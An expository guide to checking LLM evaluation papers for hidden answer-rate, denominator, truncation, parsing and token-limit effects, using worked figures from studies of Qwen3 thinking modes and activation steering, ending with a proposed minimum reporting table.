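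A reported effect is most suspect when the paper gives no answer rates. If the paper reports accuracy both over all runs and over only the runs that gave an answer, a reader can divide the first by the second to get the answer rate.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports the rates in full. It compares the thinking and non-thinking modes of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on five tests, with eight sampled runs per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Its last two columns give worst-case bounds on the forced-answer effect, calculated from the published accuracies and answer rates with the earlier formulas.

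| Test | Answer rate, thinking | Answer rate, non-thinking | All-items effect (points) | Worst-case bounds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 92.2% | 94.0% | +52.8 | +46.8 to +60.6 |
| AMC | 98.5% | 96.7% | +25.3 | +22.0 to +26.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 99.9% | 98.7% | +12.7 | +11.4 to +12.8 |
| MATH-500 | 99.6% | 99.2% | +11.3 | +10.5 to +11.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 100.0% | 99.5% | +7.8 | +7.2 to +7.8 |

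For the larger model, the rates were 94.0% and 96.0% on AIME and at least 98.3% elsewhere. The smallest lower bound across the ten comparisons is 6.1 points. Sampling error aside, thinking therefore raises accuracy on these problems at this limit, no matter what the missing answers would have been.

Before looking at the missing shares, Althoubi set a tolerance of two percentage points for the difference between the modes, and all ten comparisons met it. This test is weaker than the bounds, whose width depends on the sum of the missing shares. For the smaller model on AIME, the shares differ by only 1.8 points but add up to 13.8. If thinking had raised accuracy there by five points instead of 53, the comparison would still have passed the test, but the sign of the forced-answer effect would be unknown.

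Without the answer rates, any run scored as wrong might be a missing answer, so the AIME bounds would run from −27.8 to +80.6 points. A paper's tables are a safer source for these rates than its text. Althoubi writes that every model answered at least 92.87% of the time on every test, but the tables show 92.2% for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on AIME and 91.0% for Olmo-3-Think-7B.

### The denominator of each score

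A phrase such as "among valid responses", or a sample size that changes between conditions, may mean that the denominator excludes invalid responses. If the paper does not state the denominator, readers can sometimes infer it from the reported percentages, because the underlying counts must be whole numbers.

Verma tested whether models call software functions correctly, with and without a schema that forces every call into a readable format. Over 200 runs of Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of readable calls from 84.5% to 100% and accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%. The 52.0% must be a share of all 200 runs, since 104 out of 200 is exactly 52.0%. No whole number of correct calls out of the 169 that were readable without the schema gives that figure (87 is 51.5% and 88 is 52.1%).

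The schema therefore improved accuracy over all runs by 5.5 points, but accuracy among readable calls fell from 61.5% (104 of 169) to 57.5%. A paper that scored only readable calls would have reported a four-point loss from the same outputs. If the schema left the 169 already readable calls unchanged, 11 of the 31 it made readable were correct, a lower share than among the 169.

A score that uses only some of the answers can be unreliable even when answer rates are high. Althoubi mainly asks whether thinking makes a model's wrong answers more alike. The measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match, so it covers only problems with at least two wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the probability is 0.509 across 25 problems in thinking mode and 0.379 across 117 problems in non-thinking mode.

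Althoubi repeated the comparison on the 21 problems that qualified in both modes, which is similar to comparing within an always-answered group. The gap shrank from 0.130 to 0.084, with a 95% interval from −0.075 to +0.238. The gap stayed positive in all nine comparisons that had enough shared problems, which supports the direction of the effect better than its size, though only three of the nine intervals excluded zero.

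Some scores depend on how often the model gives an answer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour, most of them forms of steering, and measures side effects as well as the intended effect. Its side-effect measures include BBQ's bias scores, and it counts a score closer to zero as an improvement. The audit of BBQ showed that answering "unknown" more often moves the bias score on ambiguous questions towards zero, so the answer rate should be reported with that score.

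### Truncation rates

A score far below what the same model usually gets on the same test suggests truncation. Verma ran into this problem when measuring how much accuracy models lose when they have to answer in JSON, a structured data format. In the first run, Qwen3-8B got only 27.2% of GSM8K items right with free-form answers, and asking for JSON seemed to lower accuracy by 27 points, which would put it at about zero.

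The model normally gets about 92% right on this test. Verma had left thinking mode on, and the traces hit the token limit before reaching an answer. A reader could have suspected this from the score of 27.2%, which lies between the 18.0% and 56.9% that Nie and colleagues got in thinking mode with 256 and 512 tokens.

Verma then turned thinking off and repeated the test on 200 items with five random seeds. Accuracy was 90.9% with free-form answers, 95.1% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 93.9% when the software also allowed only tokens that fit a JSON grammar. Asking for JSON now raised accuracy by 4.2 points instead of lowering it by 27.

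For Llama-3.1-8B, the grammar lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 55.2%, and Verma attributes this loss to the constraint on decoding. But the published comparison reports accuracies but not truncation or answer rates, so a reader can't tell how much of the 25.3-point loss comes from wrong answers and how much from outputs that never finished.

If a paper reports the average output length but not the truncation rate, the average can be used to calculate an upper bound on the rate. Every truncated run uses the full token limit, so the truncated share cannot exceed the average length divided by the limit. In Althoubi's non-thinking runs, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,200 tokens on MATH-500 with a limit of 32,768, so at most about 3.7% of runs reached the limit. The published rate is 0.9%. An average close to the limit suggests frequent truncation, since most runs must have come close to the limit too.

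Non-thinking runs can be truncated more often than thinking runs, as they were in seven of Althoubi's ten comparisons. On GPQA-Diamond, 2.3% of Qwen3-8B's non-thinking runs hit the limit, although the average output was only 1,922 tokens. The truncated runs were probably stuck in loops.

Comparing the truncation rate with the share of missing answers can also show whether the parser extracts answers from truncated runs. On AIME, 66 of the 720 thinking runs from Qwen3-8B reached the limit, but only 56 had no answer, so the parser must have found an answer in at least ten truncated runs.

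### The parser

A paper should say how its parser or judge finds the final answer and what happens when it finds none. Verma rescored one fixed set of outputs and showed how much this can matter. A reader who doesn't have the outputs can still look for an implausible pattern across related scores.

In Verma's function-calling test, one reasoning model wrote its calls in a format the parser couldn't read. The parser treated these calls as decisions not to call, so the model looked cautious. The model scored 10.5% on requests that needed a call and 97.5% on requests where it should not make one. Verma excluded it from the comparison.

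Parsing also affects studies that count one particular wrong answer. Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined 470 questions covering 11 cognitive biases, such as base-rate neglect. Each question has a "lure", an intuitive but wrong answer. They found that the lure rate, the share of responses giving that answer, depended on the scorer and on which questions they included.

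They rescored their saved responses using only the final answer. This matters for reasoning models because a scorer that searches the whole response can count a lure that appears in the reasoning trace but is rejected there. After rescoring, the lure rate was 33.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25.5% for an R1-distilled reasoning model with the same architecture as Llama. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the rate was 19.6% in the ordinary version and 0.4% in the reasoning version.

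A lower lure rate does not establish higher accuracy, because a response can also be wrong in another way or contain no usable answer. The lure rates alone do not show which model is more accurate, since Llama's accuracy could be from 0 to 66.8% and the distilled model's from 0 to 74.5%. Liu and Sreedhar therefore analyse accuracy and the rate of other responses together with the lure rate.

The same accounting applies to their steering results. On the three categories where the models were most vulnerable, steering moved Llama's lure rate between 31% and 69% (37.5 points before rounding), and the rate changed steadily with steering strength. In the distilled model, the range was 5.0 points with no steady trend. None of Llama's outputs was incoherent, so incoherence can't explain the lower lure rates. A coherent answer can avoid the lure and still be wrong, so the lure rate cannot replace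 accuracy.

### The token limit

An effect measured at one token limit may not hold at another. A reader should be wary if the paper tests only one limit, gives the two conditions different limits, or uses a limit below the model's usual output length. For reference, Althoubi found that Qwen3-8B in thinking mode averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME. A 4,096-token limit on MATH-500 is therefore likely to truncate many thinking runs, as it did for Nie and colleagues.

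If the paper gives the number of finished runs and their accuracy, the worst-case bounds also cover the effect at every higher limit under reproducible greedy decoding, but not at lower limits, where some of the finished runs would be cut off.

A "thinking budget" may also be only a request, as it was for two of the models in Kraishan's study. When Verma prompted Qwen3-8B to reason for 256 tokens, the model used 433 on average, and when prompted to reason for 1,024, it used 735.

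### Another answer format

An intervention can change which option a model chooses without changing its judgement, even when every answer is present and correctly parsed. Suppose researchers build a steering direction from questions where C always means "expected". If steering then makes the model choose C more often, it may have changed the model's judgement or only made the model favour the letter C.

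Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separate these explanations with a test they call Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. They used NormBank, a collection of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. The test works as follows:

1. Build the steering direction with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, by averaging the difference in activations between pairs of situations with different labels.
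2. Fix the direction, the layer, the position in the text and the steering strength.
3. Ask about new situations under all six assignments of the three labels to the letters.
4. Measure how far steering raises the log-probability of the target option relative to the option it steers away from, first by the original letters and then by the current meanings.

They also subtracted the effect of random directions of the same length. The table gives averages over four models with seven to nine billion parameters.

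| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect by original letter | Effect by current meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The last column fell to about zero or below in three of the five new assignments, while the effect on the original letters remained large. If steering had changed only the judgement, the last column would have stayed clearly positive. A study that used only the original assignment would have reported the 4.63 as successful control of the model's judgement.

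Gao and colleagues then varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 108 combinations. The effect depended more on a label's place in its sequence than on its row on the page, so a direction built towards C tended to favour Z or 3. In this larger test, the label's place also mattered more than the option's meaning in three of the models, but meaning mattered more in Qwen2.5-7B.

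To check whether the models had just misunderstood the new assignments, the researchers kept only the pairs of situations that the unsteered model got right under all six. The letter still had more influence than the meaning. This selection causes no post-treatment bias because it uses only the unsteered answers.

Building the direction from activations recorded before the options appeared in the prompt almost eliminated the letter effect. Steering mostly followed the letter on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, but followed the meaning on Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, acceptable or good.

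Multiple-choice results may not carry over to written answers either. Gao and colleagues tested published steering directions for three behaviours on two Llama-2 chat models. The refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice scores and no clear effect on written responses (−0.13 on the judges' scale, interval −0.54 to +0.18). The direction for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, lowered the multiple-choice score but made written responses more sycophantic. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that grade text. A steering direction built on grammar judgements also worked on judgements of whether one sentence implies another, but steering failed when the answer format changed.

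If a paper uses the same letter for the same meaning in every test item, readers cannot tell the two explanations apart from its totals. If it shuffles the options for each item, a push towards one letter should largely cancel out in the average. Results broken down by the letter of the right answer are more useful still, because such a push would raise accuracy on items where that letter is right and lower it on the others.

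### What a paper should report

The checks would take little effort if papers published the counts behind their scores. The example below uses Althoubi's figures to fill in a minimum report for Qwen3-8B on AIME, with thinking as the treated condition.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Items, runs and token limit | 90 problems, eight runs each per condition; 32,768 tokens |
| Parser | Numerical match after standardizing the answer's format |
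| Correct answers | 520 thinking, 140 non-thinking |
| Wrong answers | 144 thinking, 537 non-thinking |
| No scorable answer | 56 thinking, 43 non-thinking; a full report would divide these into truncated, refused, unreadable and degenerate outputs |
| Runs that reached the limit | 66 thinking, 49 non-thinking, including at least 10 and 6 with an answer |
| All-items effect | +52.8 points; a full report would add an interval clustered by problem |
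| Forced-answer effect | +46.8 to +60.6 points, assuming that obtaining the missing answers leaves the others unchanged |
| Effect in the always-answered group | +54.3 to +70.2 points, without assuming monotonicity |

Althoubi also released a record of every run, with its graded answer, length and stop reason. Other researchers can use these records to pair the runs by problem, which they couldn't do with only the totals.
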